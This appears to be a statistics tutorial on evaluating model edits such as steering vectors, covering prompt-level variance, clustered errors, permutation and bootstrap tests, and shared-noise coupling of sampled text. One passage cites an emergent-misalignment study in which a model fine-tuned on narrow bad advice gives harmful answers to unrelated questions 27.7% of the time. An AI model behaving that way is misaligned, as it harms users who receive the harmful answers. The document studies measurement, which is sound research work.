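A steering vector's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so $\omega^2$ is above zero and the choice of prompts matters. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behavior. They built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, and every kind shifted the model in the intended direction on average. But steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third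 of the test prompts, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Sampling noise can't explain these reversals, because Braun and colleagues compared the model's raw scores for the two possible answers without sampling any text. However, the one-third figure counts even trivial reversals. The experiments also covered only one model and only multiple-choice questions.

An earlier study, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), found similar reversals across 40 datasets. It concluded that how well a behavior responds to steering depends mostly on the dataset, with similar results for two different models. Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), suggests that adding one fixed vector is too simple an approximation for many behaviors. The vectors worked more reliably when the training examples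 they came from pointed in similar directions.

If the effects in the flattery example (average −0.06, standard deviation 0.10) follow a bell curve, the edit increases flattery on about 27% of prompts. Reporting the estimated spread of effects alongside the average would warn readers about this.

### Why the prompt is the unit of analysis

Suppose another team tests the same edit on only 20 prompts but draws 100 samples per prompt in each arm. It has 2,000 samples per arm and treats them all as independent. Its standard error is then √(0.392/2,000), or 0.014. The correct calculation is

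$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 + 0.282/100}{20}} \approx 0.025.$$

All 100 replies to a prompt share the edit's effect on that prompt. If the team happened to choose 20 prompts on which the edit works unusually well, all 2,000 edited samples would come from those favorable prompts. Drawing more samples on the same prompts wouldn't help much, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.022. Spreading 2,000 samples over 200 prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.014.

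If the edit's average effect were zero and the variances stayed the same, a test using the wrong figure, 0.014, would report an effect about 28% of the time instead of 5%. The error is even larger for the flattery rate of a single arm, because no subtraction removes the differences between prompts. For the unedited arm, the standard error would appear to be 0.010 instead of 0.055.

Miller warns that a standard error pooled over every answer to every question is "inconsistent", meaning it doesn't approach the right value as the data grow. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on language models in psychology research, lists the same mistake among threats to validity. Its example is a researcher who analyzes 1,000 replies from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants.

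*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit of analysis can matter. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on narrow bad advice and measured how often it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The rate was 27.7% over 2,100 replies. Nadaf used the prompt cluster as the unit and got a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the replies as independent would have given an interval of about 25.8% to 29.6%.

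The variation between prompts matters unless a claim concerns only the prompts in the experiment. In that case, the sampling variance is the only relevant noise. Wang's example is a driving test whose questions are all published in advance. For the team with 20 prompts, the standard error for this narrower claim would be √(0.282/2,000), or 0.012. The team could then say that the edit reduced flattery on those 20 prompts, but not that it reduces flattery in general.

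### Paraphrases and other related prompts

Researchers often enlarge a set of prompts by rewording each one. An edit is likely to have similar effects on the model's responses to two versions of the same request, so those versions provide less information than two unrelated prompts. The unit of analysis should therefore be the group of paraphrases.

Suppose the flattery team's 200 prompts were really 40 requests, each worded in five ways. Let 0.008 of the variance in the edit's effect lie between requests and 0.002 between wordings of the same request. With ten samples per prompt, the standard error is

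$$\sqrt{\frac{0.008}{40} + \frac{0.002 + 0.028}{200}} \approx 0.019,$$

compared with 0.014 for 200 unrelated prompts. With one sample per prompt, grouping barely matters, because sampling noise dominates and the standard error only rises from 0.038 to 0.040. To get the right answer from the data, the team can average the five paired differences for each request and compute the standard error from the resulting 40 numbers.

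Survey statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. It equals $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same group. In the example with ten samples per prompt, $\rho$ is 0.008/0.038, or 0.21, so the design effect is about 2.89 and the standard error grows by a factor of 1.70.

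The loss can be much larger for the score of a single model. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used groups of mathematics problems, each made up of variants of one template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual 95% intervals ignored the grouping, and in the second case they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Grouping mattered less for software tasks grouped by project, where only about 3% of the variance in success lay between projects.

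Clustered standard errors account for correlations between items in the same group. On real test results, Miller found that this correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 and 1.10 in two tests with questions about shared reading passages, and by 1.88 for mathematics questions translated into several languages.

These corrections become unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum. It notes that with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate has an actual rate of 8–12%. Qiu therefore suggests estimating $\rho$ from earlier data and widening the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. For average scores on the mathematics problems, this brought coverage back to 93–98% in the designs with grouped problems.

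### McNemar's test

McNemar's test applies when each prompt has one sample per arm and every score is 0 or 1. Suppose the flattery team gets these results on its 200 prompts:

| | Edited reply flatters | Edited reply doesn't flatter |
|---|---|---|
| **Unedited reply flatters** | 24 | 36 |
| **Unedited reply doesn't flatter** | 24 | 116 |

The unedited model flatters on 60 prompts and the edited model on 48, a drop of six points. The two replies get the same score on 140 prompts, which say nothing about the direction of any effect. On the other 60, flattery disappeared 36 times and appeared 24 times. If the edit does nothing on any prompt, each of these changes was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting at least 36 heads in 60 tosses:

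$$p = 2\sum_{k=36}^{60}\binom{60}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{60} = 2 \times 0.0775 = 0.155.$$

This is slightly higher than the rough value of 0.12 from the bell-curve calculation in the first section. The exact test accounts for the counts being whole numbers.

Two runs of the unedited model would also disagree on about 60 prompts, because the expected number is 200 × 2 × 0.150. The 60 disagreements here therefore don't show that the edit changed the model's behavior on those prompts, and the 24 prompts where flattery appeared aren't evidence that the edit caused it. Only the imbalance between 36 and 24 is evidence about whether the edit had an effect.

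Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, used McNemar's test on sampled text. They built steering vectors for figures of speech from examples in one language and applied them while models wrote in another. Each of their 408 comparisons used about 500 prompts. On average, steering raised the share of replies with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. After a correction for the number of tests, 233 comparisons showed a significant increase and 6 a significant decrease. Gains varied widely between figures of speech, averaging 17.2 points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm.

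McNemar's test can't directly use several samples per prompt. Entering ten pairs of replies to the same prompt as separate cases would wrongly treat them as independent. Reducing the ten scores to a majority vote would change the quantity being estimated, much as greedy decoding does.

### The sign-flip permutation test

The sign-flip test works with any number of samples per prompt and any kind of score. If the edit does nothing on any prompt, the two arms' scores for a prompt come from the same distribution, so each paired difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. The test simulates this null hypothesis by flipping the sign of each of the 200 paired differences with probability one half and averaging the results. It repeats this 9,999 times and counts how often the simulated average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided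 by 10,000.

With one sample per prompt and scores of 0 and 1, the result matches McNemar's exact test, apart from a little simulation error. With ten samples per prompt, a drop of six points would give a p-value close to 0.0001, the smallest that 9,999 flips can produce. Nadaf notes that a p-value at this limit reflects the number of permutations and isn't a precise estimate. The number of prompts also limits how small the p-value can be. Five prompts have only 32 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

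Nadaf's main use of the test compared how strongly the first step of training would push the model towards harmful answers when it trained on insecure code and when it trained on the same code presented as teaching material. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.99 across 75 prompt clusters. Pairing removed this shared variation, and the test detected a difference of only about 7% of the baseline. The difference was positive in 69% of clusters.

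The test is exact for the hypothesis that the edit has no effect on any prompt. For the weaker hypothesis that the average effect is zero, it also requires the paired differences to be symmetric around zero, although this matters less as the number of prompts grows. Suppose an edit lowers the flattery rate by 2 points on 95% of prompts and raises it by 38 points on the other 5%. The average effect is zero, but a random set of 20 prompts has a 36% chance of including none of the prompts where the rate rises. With enough samples per prompt, all 20 differences would then be negative, and the exact p-value would be about 0.000002. Any other test would have the same problem, because the data would contain no prompts of the rarer kind.

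### The bootstrap over prompts

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval by imitating the choice of a new set of prompts:

1. Compute the paired difference for each of the 200 prompts.
2. Draw 200 of these differences at random with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the ends of the interval.

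For the results in the McNemar table, this gives an interval of about −0.135 to 0.015. The resampling must draw prompts, keeping each prompt's edited and unedited scores together. If the prompts come in groups of paraphrases, it should draw whole groups, and the sign-flip test should flip all the differences in a group together.

Wang shows that the standard error formula, the bootstrap and the sign test (the same calculation as McNemar's exact test) give nearly the same answer when there are many questions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average of many scores, because the formula is easier. The bootstrap is more useful for outcomes other than averages, such as a ratio of two rates.

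The bootstrap fails when there are too few units to resample. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, intervals from resampling templates contained the true score 85% of the time instead of the intended 95%. For software tasks from two projects, the intervals contained it 53% of the time. With a single project they never did, because every resample was identical.

### What to do with few prompts

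The usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is too poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, and checked how often different intervals contained the true success rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

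The failure is most obvious for rare behaviors. If an edited model flatters on none of 20 prompts, the estimated standard error is zero, so the usual interval for the flattery rate runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single rate. The Wilson interval, which remains sensible near 0% and 100%, runs from 0% to 16% here. A Bayesian interval that starts with every rate equally plausible and updates on the data runs from 0.1% to 16%. With 60 flattering replies out of 200, the choice hardly matters, since the usual interval is 24% to 36% and the Wilson interval is 24% to 37%.

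For paired comparisons, they propose a Bayesian method that estimates the success rate in each arm and the correlation between the arms. It draws 10,000 combinations of these values from a broad starting distribution, weights each by how probable it makes the observed results, and resamples them in proportion to their weights. The percentiles of the resampled differences in rates give the interval. In the simulations with few questions, the non-Bayesian intervals fell far short of their stated coverage, while this method came much closer. They propose a similar method for grouped questions, where clustered standard errors also failed in small datasets.

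These simulations favored the Bayesian methods because the simulated results came from the same distributions that the methods assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also tested cases where the assumptions were wrong, and the Bayesian methods' coverage was generally no worse than that of the usual intervals, and often better. They accept that the usual intervals work with thousands of questions. They argue for switching anyway because researchers can't easily tell in advance how many questions are enough, and the alternatives do no worse on large datasets.

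The paired Bayesian method takes a single 0-or-1 score per prompt in each arm, so it doesn't directly fit the team with 20 prompts and 100 samples on each. That team can compute an ordinary interval from its 20 paired differences, replacing 1.96 with the multiplier from Student's t distribution because the standard error is estimated from little data. For 20 differences the multiplier is 2.09, and the interval is about 5.3 points either way.

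## What does sharing random numbers between the two arms do?

With one sample per prompt, sampling accounts for 97% of the variance in the flattery team's comparison. The team can reduce this noise without generating more text by using the same random numbers for the edited and unedited replies to each prompt. The two replies' scores then tend to shift in the same direction, so part of the noise cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other.

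### The covariance identity

For any two random quantities $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

Let $A$ be the edited score and $B$ the unedited score on one prompt. If the team generates the two replies independently, the covariance of $A$ and $B$ is zero. If the scores tend to be high together and low together, the covariance is positive and the difference $A - B$ varies less than it would with independent replies.

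Sharing random numbers between the two arms doesn't bias the estimate of the average effect. Each arm still draws its text from its own distribution, and the mean of a difference is the difference of the means, even when the two quantities are correlated. Sharing can change the variance of the estimate, which falls if the two arms' scores are positively correlated, stays the same if they are uncorrelated, and rises if they are negatively correlated.

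Suppose the team draws $K$ pairs of replies per prompt, with fresh random numbers for each pair. The formula from the previous section becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_E^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_U\sigma_E}{K}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores within a prompt. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the subtracted term is 2 × 0.4 × √(0.150 × 0.132), or 0.113. The sampling part of the variance falls from 0.282 to 0.169.

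| Samples per prompt in each arm | Standard error, independent draws | Standard error, shared draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

With one sample per prompt and an observed drop of six points, sharing random numbers narrows the 95% interval from (−0.135, 0.015) to (−0.119, −0.001). Independent draws would need about 325 prompts to match the precision that shared numbers give with 200. The gain is smaller with ten samples per prompt, because more of the variance then comes from the edit's effect differing between prompts, which sharing doesn't reduce.

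Sharing random numbers also makes McNemar's test more sensitive, because it reduces the expected number of prompts on which the two replies get different scores from about 60 to about 37. A drop of six points might then consist of 24 prompts where flattery disappeared and 12 where it appeared, instead of 36 and 24. The exact p-value would be 0.065 instead of 0.155. The test remains valid because sharing doesn't favor changes in either direction when the two flattery rates are equal.

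### Common random numbers in simulation

Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1992 paper by Glasserman and Yao, *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, as a source for it.

The gain in precision can be large when the two simulated systems behave alike. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compares tax policies that a program learned with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households. Each of 22 random seeds was used for one run with the basic income and one without. Across training goals, the correlation between outcomes with the same seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for output per person and wealth inequality. In one comparison, the basic income changed a standard measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The paired analysis gave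 a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027, while an analysis that treated the 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018. Researchers therefore have to analyze the paired differences as well as share the seeds.

The random numbers also have to stay aligned between the two arms. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes how this can fail in epidemic simulations that take every random number from a single stream. If an intervention changes who becomes infected, later events can receive different numbers than in the baseline run, even though both runs started from the same seed. Language-model software can avoid the simplest version of this problem by drawing one number for every token in the vocabulary at every step, so that both arms use the same numbers at the same position in the reply.

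### Gumbel-max sampling with three tokens

Gumbel-max sampling is a way of turning such a set of numbers into a token:

1. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, draw a number $u_i$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Convert it into $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, known as Gumbel noise.
3. Add $g_i$ to the natural logarithm of the token's probability.
4. Choose the token with the highest total.

To share random numbers, the software uses the same noise in both arms but adds it to each arm's own log-probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the edit moves some probability from A to B. The random numbers 0.441, 0.578 and 0.259 give noise of about 0.2, 0.6 and −0.3:

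| Token | Unedited probability | Edited probability | Noise | Unedited total | Edited total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | **−0.49** | −0.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.60 | **−0.32** |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.91 | −1.91 |

The unedited arm chooses A and the edited arm chooses B. With noise of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, the unedited totals are 0.21, −1.10 and −1.21, and the edited totals are −0.02, −0.82 and −1.21, so both arms choose A.

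This procedure selects each token with exactly its own probability. Choosing the highest total is the same as choosing the smallest value of $-\ln(u_i)/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the token's probability. That value behaves like the waiting time until an alarm that goes off at an average rate of $p_i$. If the alarms run independently, the chance that a given one goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. Since the probabilities sum to 1, that chance is $p_i$.

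Many researchers already use this method without knowing it. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements it. With such a sampler, sharing random numbers means running both arms with the same seed, which requires no extra computation.

The seed should be the same in both arms but different for each prompt and each repeated sample. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) shows that when a model answers a whole set of multiple-choice questions with one seed, the same noise favors the same answer letters on every question. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the shares of A, B, C and D answers varied 11.8 times as much between runs as they did after shuffling each question's answers across runs. With independent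 draws the ratio was 1.03. The number of correct answers didn't vary more than expected, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. But if one opening word leads to flattery on most prompts, a single seed could raise or lower the flattery score on all of them together, and a standard error calculated as if the prompts were independent would be wrong.

### How often both arms choose the same token

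Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2025), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, derive the exact probability that two arms with the same Gumbel noise choose the same token. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities of token $i$ in the unedited and edited arms, and let $E_i = -\ln u_i$. Both arms choose token $i$ if, for every other token $j$,

$$\frac{E_i}{p_i} < \frac{E_j}{p_j} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{E_i}{q_i} < \frac{E_j}{q_j}.$$

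Rearranging, $E_j$ must be greater than $E_i$ times the larger of $p_j/p_i$ and $q_j/q_i$. Call that larger ratio $m_{ij}$. The condition is then $E_i < E_j/m_{ij}$ for every other token. In terms of alarms, $E_i$ has a rate of 1 and each $E_j/m_{ij}$ has a rate of $m_{ij}$, so $E_i$ comes first with probability $1/(1+\sum_{j\neq i} m_{ij})$. The 1 in the denominator equals the ratio for token $i$ itself, so it can go into the sum. Adding up over all the tokens that both arms might choose gives

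$$P(\text{same token}) = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sum_j \max\left(p_j/p_i,\; q_j/q_i\right)}.$$

In the three-token example, the denominator for A is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the probability that both arms choose A is 0.40. For B, the denominator is 1.667 + 1 + 0.667 = 3.333 and the probability is 0.30. For C, the denominator is 2.5 + 2 + 1 = 5.5 and the probability is 0.18. The arms therefore choose the same token with a total probability of 0.88.

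Independent draws would agree with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36.

### Other ways to couple the draws

A coupling is any rule for drawing two samples jointly that leaves each one's own distribution unchanged. Gumbel-max sampling with shared noise is one example. Maximal coupling makes the two samples agree as often as possible:

1. Draw the unedited token as usual.
2. Use the same token in the edited arm with probability $q_i/p_i$, or with certainty if the edit didn't lower its probability.
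3. Otherwise, choose the edited token from those whose probability rose, in proportion to how much each one rose.

In the example, the edited arm always copies the other arm's token if it is B or C, and copies A with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. When it rejects A, it takes B, the only token that the edit made more likely. The arms agree with probability 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90, which is the sum of each token's smaller probability across the two arms and the highest agreement any coupling can achieve.

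Inverse-transform sampling, described in the first section, uses a random number to pick a point on a line of probabilities. Both arms can use the same number, but how often they agree depends on the order of the tokens on the line. In the order A, B, C, the arms disagree only when the number falls between 0.4 and 0.5, so they agree with probability 0.90. In the order A, C, B, the edit shifts both ends of C's interval, so the arms also disagree between 0.6 and 0.7, and the probability of agreement falls to 0.80.

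| Method | Probability of choosing the same token |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.36 |
| Inverse transform, order A, C, B | 0.80 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.88 |
| Inverse transform, order A, B, C | 0.90 |
| Maximal coupling | 0.90 |

Token order matters more with a larger vocabulary. Suppose 50 tokens each have a probability of 0.02, and an edit moves 0.01 of probability from the first token to the last. Every boundary between tokens shifts by half a token's width, so with inverse-transform sampling the two arms draw the same token only 51% of the time, compared with 98% for Gumbel-max and 99% for maximal coupling.

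Maximal coupling needs both arms' probabilities at each step, so the software has to run the two arms together or store the probabilities from one of them. Gumbel-max needs only the shared seed, so the team could generate its unedited replies now and the edited ones next month, or add a third arm later. Daliri and colleagues show that this convenience reduces agreement only a little. Let $D$ be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Under maximal coupling, the two arms choose the same token with probability $1-D$. Under Gumbel-max, that probability is at least $(1-D)/(1+D)$, and no method that samples each arm without using the other's probabilities can guarantee more for every pair of distributions. In the three-token example $D$ is 0.1, so the guarantee is 0.82.

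Gumbel-max usually does better than this guarantee. Daliri and colleagues tested it on next-token probabilities from two Gemma models, with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters, and agreement was often close to the maximum. With only two possible tokens, agreement always equals the maximum.

### From matching tokens to matching scores

The flattery team cares about agreement between tokens only because it can make the scores correlate. Corvelo Benz and colleagues studied this correlation between scores in comparisons of different models on benchmark questions. Their first proposition, the covariance identity, is that the difference between the two models' scores has a higher variance under independent generation than under shared generation, by twice the covariance between their scores on the same prompt.

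Their second proposition proves that sharing always reduces the variance for questions with two possible one-token answers. The sampler must have a property called counterfactual stability, which Gumbel-max sampling has. With this property, if the noise makes one model choose A, and a second model gives A better odds relative to B, the same noise can't make the second model choose B. The model more likely to give the right answer therefore gives it whenever the other model does.

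Suppose a prompt offers a flattering and a non-flattering option, and the edit lowers the chance of the flattering one from 0.30 to 0.24. With shared noise, the edited model flatters only when the unedited model does, so their choices differ 6% of the time. With independent draws, they would differ 40% of the time. Sharing noise reduces the variance of the difference from 0.392 to 0.056. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note, though, that researchers could read the two probabilities directly in this case.

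The third proposition allows any number of one-token answers, only one of them correct. It proves that Gumbel-max sampling with shared noise reduces the variance if the two models' probabilities are close enough, but doesn't say how close. For one-token answers, closeness seems to affect only the size of the reduction. Each model's score can only rise as the noise on the correct token increases, and can only fall as the noise on any other token increases. Since the noise values are independent and none of them can move the two scores in opposite directions, the scores can't be negatively correlated.

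With inverse-transform sampling, sharing random numbers can increase the variance of the difference between the arms. Suppose the unedited arm samples A or B with equal probability, the edited arm samples B or C with equal probability, and only B is flattering. If the tokens are ordered A, B, C, the unedited arm samples B when the random number is above 0.5, and the edited arm samples B when it is below 0.5. The two arms then never both sample B, so the difference varies more than it would with independent random numbers.

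The guarantee for Gumbel-max also does not extend to longer replies. Two coupled texts fork at the first token where they differ. After the fork, the same noise acts on different texts and may push one towards flattery and the other away from it, so the experimenter has to measure whether sharing still helps.

### Results on benchmarks

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested six Llama models. Three had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the other three were quantized copies of the largest, which store its weights less precisely. The main benchmark was MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question ten times, giving a single letter and using new random numbers each time.

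For the 1-billion and 3-billion models on college computer science questions, the scores were positively correlated when the models shared noise. Estimating the difference in accuracy with an average error of about 0.034 took 40% fewer samples than with independent draws. For very similar models, the reduction was as high as 75%. A 40% reduction implies a within-question correlation of at least 0.4, because the variance of the difference can't fall by a larger share than the correlation, so the 0.4 in the flattery example is realistic for one-letter answers.

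Savings were less reliable elsewhere. On mathematics and programming problems, the 8-billion-parameter model and its most precise quantized copy still needed fewer samples, but other pairs had no positive correlation and needed as many as before. For very different models, the correlation was essentially zero. Among pairs from a set of eight Qwen models, sharing saved at least 10% of samples for about 40% of pairs on college computer science questions, 61% on mathematics problems and 32% on programming problems. These savings apply to differences in average scores. Win rates, for which a judge picks the better of two replies, can themselves change when models share random numbers.

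### Does a small edit benefit?

Sharing random numbers should work well for a small edit to one model, because the two arms have the same vocabulary, which the method requires, and nearly the same weights and activations. At a steering strength of zero, the two replies are identical, so their scores don't differ. As the strength increases, the arms' token probabilities differ more and the replies diverge sooner. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also expect the largest gains when comparing fine-tuned or quantized versions of the same model, because those versions are similar to each other.

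No one seems to have published a measurement of the gain in precision for steering vectors, ablations or clamped features. Ravfogel and colleagues used shared Gumbel noise with interventions inside a model, but they wanted to find out what a particular text would have been under the intervention, not to estimate an average effect more precisely.

In the closest measurement, Zhang and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with versions of itself saved after 10, 50 and 250 steps of reinforcement learning. A judge model scored replies of up to 768 tokens from 1 to 10. With 16 samples per prompt on 128 prompts, shared Gumbel noise reduced the standard error to 0.83–0.88 of its value under independent sampling, so the variance fell by about 23–32%. In the flattery example, the standard error with one sample per prompt is 0.038 without sharing and 0.030 at a correlation of 0.4.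 Reducing that example's sampling variance by 23–32% would give a standard error of 0.032 to 0.034.

This evidence suggests that 0.4 may be optimistic for long replies. But the figures combine all three comparisons, and the version trained for only 10 steps may have benefited more than the others. A steering vector could also change the text more or less than this training did.

The flattery team can estimate the correlation $\rho$ in its pilot by drawing several pairs of replies per prompt and computing the covariance between the edited and unedited scores within each prompt. It then averages these covariances over prompts and divides by $\sigma_U\sigma_E$. Pooling the pairs from all prompts first would overestimate $\rho$, because prompts that invite flattery raise both scores even when the draws are independent.

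### Saving on scoring

Coupling can also reduce the cost of human raters or judge models. If the model gives the same reply to a prompt with and without the edit, the two scores cancel, so neither reply needs scoring. If this happened on 60 of the flattery team's 200 prompts, the team would have to score only 280 of its 400 replies. The 60 prompts would still count in the average, each with a difference of zero.

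Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. Before any scoring, their software works out which replies affect the requested comparison and which cancel. To get more identical replies, they applied maximal coupling to whole texts instead of single tokens. For one edited and one unedited arm, the procedure would be:

1. Draw an unedited reply and compute its probability in both arms.
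2. Use it as the edited reply too, with probability equal to the edited probability divided by the unedited one, or with certainty if that ratio exceeds 1.
3. Otherwise, draw replies from the edited arm until one passes a second random check. A reply passes with probability 1 minus its unedited probability divided by its edited probability, and never passes if the result is negative.

They tested the method on two small models after eight training steps with a very low learning rate, using 32 prompts and 64 samples per prompt. The software first removed duplicate replies. With whole-text coupling, skipping replies that cancelled then cut the number left to score by 55.8% for a Qwen model and 90.1% for SmolLM2. With shared Gumbel noise, the reductions were only 4.4% and 39.7%. With independent sampling, almost nothing cancelled because identical replies were rare.

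In the comparison after reinforcement learning, whole-text coupling reached the target precision with eight samples per prompt, while independent sampling needed sixteen. The combined cost of generation and scoring fell by 46–51%. With the same number of samples, whole-text coupling reduced the standard error to 0.72–0.77 of its value under independent sampling, a larger reduction than shared Gumbel noise achieved.

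The savings in scoring disappear if researchers also want the average score in the unedited arm, because they then have to score every distinct reply. The flattery team would probably want to report that the rate fell from 0.30 to 0.24, not only that it fell by six points. It could score a random subset of the identical replies to estimate the two rates, while still using every prompt to estimate the difference.

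*Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026) extends feedback sharing to more than two arms, such as an unedited model and several steering strengths. It may be impossible to couple every pair of three or more distributions maximally at the same time, so the method links the arms in a tree and applies maximal coupling only along the links. Linked arms that make the same choice in the same situation share one piece of feedback, and each mismatch along a link requires one more. Each arm still behaves exactly as it would alone, so the estimated differences remain unbiased.

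Wen tested this on 12 language models choosing the better of two replies, and on six combinations of model and prompt format answering multiple-choice questions. In these two tests, the method needed about 80% and 40% of the feedback that separate experiments would use to reach similar precision. With the same amount of feedback as separate experiments, the better of two trees reduced the median variance by about 67% and 31%. The models' choices were fixed in advance, so these gains came from sharing questions and feedback rather than from sharing the noise in text generation. For steered models writing long replies, the savings would depend on how often neighboring steering strengths produce exactly the same text.

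## What limits shared random numbers in practice?

Sharing random numbers reduces noise only if it makes the two arms' scores rise and fall together. In long replies the texts soon differ, which weakens this correlation. Ordinary software also often fails to give both arms the same numbers. Even when the sharing works, researchers can draw overly strong conclusions from a matched pair of texts.

### Texts fork early

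Long replies are likely to fork even when the two arms nearly always agree on the next token. If the arms choose the same token 99% of the time when they have agreed so far, only about 5% of pairs (0.99³⁰⁰) are still identical after 300 tokens.

| Length in tokens | Still identical at 99% agreement | Still identical at 99.9% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
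| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A fork matters less if it comes after the part of the reply that determines the score. If forked pairs score like independent draws, the correlation $\rho$ between the arms' scores is roughly the share of pairs that haven't forked by the end of that part. If the model flatters in its first 30 tokens or not at all, $\rho$ is about 0.74 at 99% agreement, and the flattery team's standard error with one sample per prompt falls from 0.038 to 0.020. If flattery can appear anywhere in 300 tokens, $\rho$ is about 0.05 and the standard error only falls to 0.037.

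The rate at which real texts fork varies, because forks happen mostly where the model has several plausible ways to continue. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are almost certain, so both arms will nearly always sample them.

### How soon texts fork under two decoding rules

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, measured forks between decoding rules, not between an edited and an unedited model. These rules discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a set total, and min-p keeps every token at least a set fraction as probable as the top one. Each rule keeps the top part of the same list, sorted by probability, so for any two rules, one selection always contains the other.

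This makes maximal coupling simple:

1. Draw a token using the rule that keeps more tokens.
2. If the other rule also keeps that token, use it in both arms.
3. Otherwise, draw a new token for the other arm from its shorter list, and let the two texts continue independently.

The toy vocabulary from the first section has token probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. If one rule keeps the top three tokens and the other keeps the top two, they pick the same token with probability 0.839/0.981, or about 0.86.

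Khanbayov and Kurban compared min-p with top-p on 200 school mathematics problems, using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. 73% of the pairs had forked within 256 tokens, and 93.5% within 1,024. The first figure implies an average agreement of about 99.5% per token. If that rate were constant, only 0.5% of pairs would have remained identical after 1,024 tokens, but 6.5% did, probably because some problems leave the model with fewer real choices than others. When a model trained for long reasoning worked on competition problems, the estimated probability of a fork within 1,024 tokens was 99.9%.

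The coupling still made the comparisons more precise. In the four comparisons with statistically significant gains, it cut the variance by a factor of 1.3 to 3.8 relative to a baseline that used the same prompts in both arms but independent draws. A fifth comparison gave a factor of 18.7, which was not significant, probably because the model's accuracy was close to guessing and made the ratio unstable. Single runs with Qwen models of four sizes gave factors between 1.2 and 2.1.

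The largest significant gain, 3.8, came from comparing min-p with top-p on school mathematics, with replies of 256 tokens. About 73% of the pairs forked, which would have limited the gain to about 1.4 if forked pairs had scored like independent draws. Forked replies therefore still tended to be right or wrong together, possibly in part because the model kept writing until it reached the length limit, so some forks came after it had given its answer.

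The variance depended heavily on the method of sharing. In the same comparison, using the same seed in both arms gave 3.9 times the variance of maximal coupling, no better than independent draws. Inverse-transform sampling with shared numbers gave 2.0 times the variance of maximal coupling. With shared Gumbel noise, the two arms would agree exactly as often as with maximal coupling for these rules, but Khanbayov and Kurban did not run it.

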